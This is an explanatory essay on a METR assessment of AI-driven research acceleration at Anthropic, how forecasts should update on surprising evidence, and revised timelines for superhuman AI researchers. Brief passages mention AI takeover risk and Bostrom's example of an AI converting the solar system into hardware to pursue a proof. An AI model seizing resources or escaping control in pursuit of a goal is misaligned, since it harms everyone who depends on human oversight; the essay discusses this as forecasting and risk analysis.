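On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, quotes the researchers' list of what they could access, which includes test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

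METR found that Anthropic's scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The news agency AP quotes METR's summary that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before. Overall, METR thinks the company is improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

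METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it lasted. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives:

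1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

On this estimate, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. If the total speedup were 1.3 times, the same calculation would give 1.24, which would be modest help. If it were 3 times, the result would be 2.6, which would transform the field.

So far AI mostly assists people. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

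In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

Records of code are a little more objective. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argued that this implies researchers' total output more than doubled. For illustration, suppose output grows with the square root of the amount of code, because researchers have other work that AI doesn't speed up. Eight times the code then means √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Kwa's conclusion, which some of Kwa's colleagues at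 METR dispute, assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025.

Readers can check little of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Anthropic had set two years of progress in one year as a threshold for stronger safeguards, and said in an August report that it had not reached that threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR did publish one conclusion unfavourable to Anthropic, which was that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration.

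According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, which leaves AI's share uncertain. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and a company that is behind can adopt methods that others have found. Faster growth in spending doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, since money also pays for staff, data and experiments. METR saw internal records, which gives its estimate some weight, but the redactions prevent anyone from testing it against the economists' explanation. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore better than the evidence that AI caused most of the speedup.

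METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison, and that its index measures tasks that are easy to check. A company could use AI to keep improving at such tasks, and the index would show rapid progress even if the company's models never learned to choose a research direction.

### How far a surprise should move a forecast

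New evidence should change a forecast only to the extent that the evidence was unexpected. Someone who was sure in 2025 that AI would soon prove famous theorems had already allowed for this in their timeline, so they have little reason to shorten it now.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that the main obstacle to AGI is either serial reasoning or judgement, at even odds, and that two forecasters, Ana and Ben, agree on these chances:

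| Situation | Chance of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Serial reasoning is the obstacle, and AI solves it | 80% |
| Serial reasoning is the obstacle, and AI doesn't solve it | 10% |
| Judgement is the obstacle | 25% |

Both treat hard proofs as the sign that AI has solved serial reasoning. Ana gives such proofs a 20% chance and Ben gives them 80%, whichever obstacle is the real one. Their forecasts at the start are:

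Ana: 0.5 × (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%) + 0.5 × 25% = 24.5%

Ben: 0.5 × (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 10%) + 0.5 × 25% = 45.5%

Then the proofs appear, and both arrive at the same figure:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 25% = 52.5%

Ana's forecast rises by 28 percentage points and Ben's by 7. If the proofs had not appeared, both forecasts would have ended at 17.5%, and Ben's would have changed more.

The example takes for granted that skill at proofs carries over. Suppose instead that, when serial reasoning is the obstacle, proofs give only an even chance that AI has solved it for research as well. The forecast after the proofs is then 35%:

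0.5 × (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10%) + 0.5 × 25% = 35%

Doubt about that one premise removes half of the difference between 17.5% and 52.5%.

Now go back to the original assumptions and add the finding that models still do poorly on judgement tasks. If that weakness is three times likelier when judgement is the obstacle, the even odds become three to one in favour of judgement:

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 25% = 38.75%

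Both forecasts fall to about 39%. Ana's is still well above where it started, but Ben's is almost 7 points below. Someone who expected the proofs can reasonably finish 2026 with a longer timeline than they started with. This holds only if Ana and Ben didn't already know about the weakness. If they chose even odds because of it, they would be counting the same evidence twice.

Most of the forecasters who put a Millennium Prize solution decades away were in Ana's position. Harth's view did allow for fast progress on proofs, but the proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against his expectation that models would gain reliable steps one at a time.

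### The Riemann proof as a warning sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky sees the Riemann proof as a warning of dangerously advanced AI, not merely as a sign that people had underestimated AI at mathematics. Understanding AI quotes him calling the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and comparing the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of enriched uranium.

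The problem appeared in writing about AI risk long before 2026. In Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware for the task. The story is about what a superintelligence might do with a harmless-sounding goal. It doesn't imply that only a superintelligence could find a proof, and Alpöge and Claude found one in about six weeks.

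The proof's strength as a warning sign depends on how much more likely it was if dangerously advanced AI is close than if such AI is still far off. People who named the hypothesis in advance as a warning sign could reasonably have thought a proof very unlikely if such AI was far off, because the only known way to solve such a problem was with the broad abilities of a great mathematician. Training on huge numbers of problems with automatic checks opened another way. The proof is therefore less surprising in a world where AI is superb at mathematics but mediocre at much else, which makes it a weaker sign of danger than it seemed in 2014.

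*Understanding AI* suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. The usual precedent is chess, which people once associated with general intelligence, but which computers mastered while they were still very bad at things people find easy. The comparison is limited because a chess program can only play chess, while Claude also writes much of Anthropic's code and answers questions in every field. *Understanding AI* also notes that the mathematics involved seems similar to the optimisation that makes models more capable, though the resemblance is loose. Treating progress on proofs as a moderately strong warning sign would be consistent with both the breadth of Claude's abilities and its failures on whole research projects.

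### Forecasts since METR's study

Five days after METR's study, the AI Futures Project moved its timelines sharply forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. The lower is a "superhuman AI researcher", which exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. The higher is AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Clark's milestone is a system that trains a more powerful successor with no human involved. Mowshowitz gave a forecast for the superhuman AI researcher in thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

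| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | AI trains its own successor | 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
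| Mowshowitz | Late 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast so much because it had not expected a result like METR's. Like the calculation above, it took the study to mean that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive version of its model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. The team calls the study its biggest single reason for changing the forecast. The Riemann proof played no part, because the new forecast came out ten days before it.

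One of the team's methods extrapolates "research taste", the ability to choose good ideas and experiments, at its recent rate of progress and puts the superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Another extends the productivity gains that staff report and gives mid-2028. A third extends the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated and gives late 2027. When the team kept only the versions of its model that matched an acceleration of 1.7 times, the median was February 2027. The median was later when the team also required an acceleration of only 1.2 times in May 2026.

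This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since several of the methods start from data about a single company. Extrapolating research taste also depends on the disputed premise about transfer, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while research taste is a matter of judgement. If taste improves more slowly than benchmark scores, 2027 is too early. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind its recent models, which gives some reason to expect taste to improve more slowly.

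The team has moved its dates in both directions before. In January 2026, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had pushed fully autonomous programming back to the early 2030s and superintelligence to about 2034. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to forecast the automated coder's arrival from how much AI speeds up engineers, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need.

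According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range. In 2025, Greenblatt had put the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 at 15%. Redwood Research's spring 2026 post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* asked Anthropic to publish the wording of its staff survey and how long people had spent answering. A 1.7 times acceleration in overall progress is arguably stronger evidence than a self-reported fourfold gain in employee productivity, because overall progress also depends on experiments that more productive employees can't speed up.

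Paul Christiano, who once thought olympiad gold by 2025 unlikely, now sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #194*. Mowshowitz agrees that the danger is real but thinks many people have changed their forecasts too much. In his view, METR's report shouldn't have been such a shock, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

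Naam draws the opposite conclusion from company data. In influential forecasts, AI can complete tasks by 2027 that take people years, yet the agents inside OpenAI and Google reliably complete only tasks of a few minutes. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly, since a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. Seven doublings would take about three years at OpenAI's recent pace for 50% success, but its pace for 80% success was close to zero, and at that rate the gap would not close.

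Naam's figures and METR's can both be right. A company can speed up its research with agents that reliably complete only short tasks, as long as people divide up the work, correct mistakes and decide what to try next. A superhuman AI researcher would have to do all of that itself. METR's study therefore supports a forecast of faster progress more directly than a forecast of when AI will replace researchers.

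*tportal* reports that Gary Marcus called *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's original scenario, a work of fiction and some of its conclusions science-fiction nonsense. He said this before the evidence of 2026, but his objection that AI is too unreliable still applies to Naam's figures. In the same article, Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk, said that such a scenario would require many more practical skills for dealing with a complicated world, and that society changes slowly. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect a delay between capable AI and large economic effects, but a weaker reason to expect a delay in AI research, because the companies that build the models can use them before anyone else.

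What happens by the end of 2027 will only partly test these forecasts. A forecaster who gives a 45% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by then gives a 55% chance of none, while a sceptic who gives a 10% chance of one gives a 90% chance of none. If none exists by then, the sceptic's opinion should gain weight relative to the other forecaster's by a factor of 90/55, or about 1.6. If one does, the other forecaster's opinion should gain relative weight by a factor of 45/10, or 4.5.
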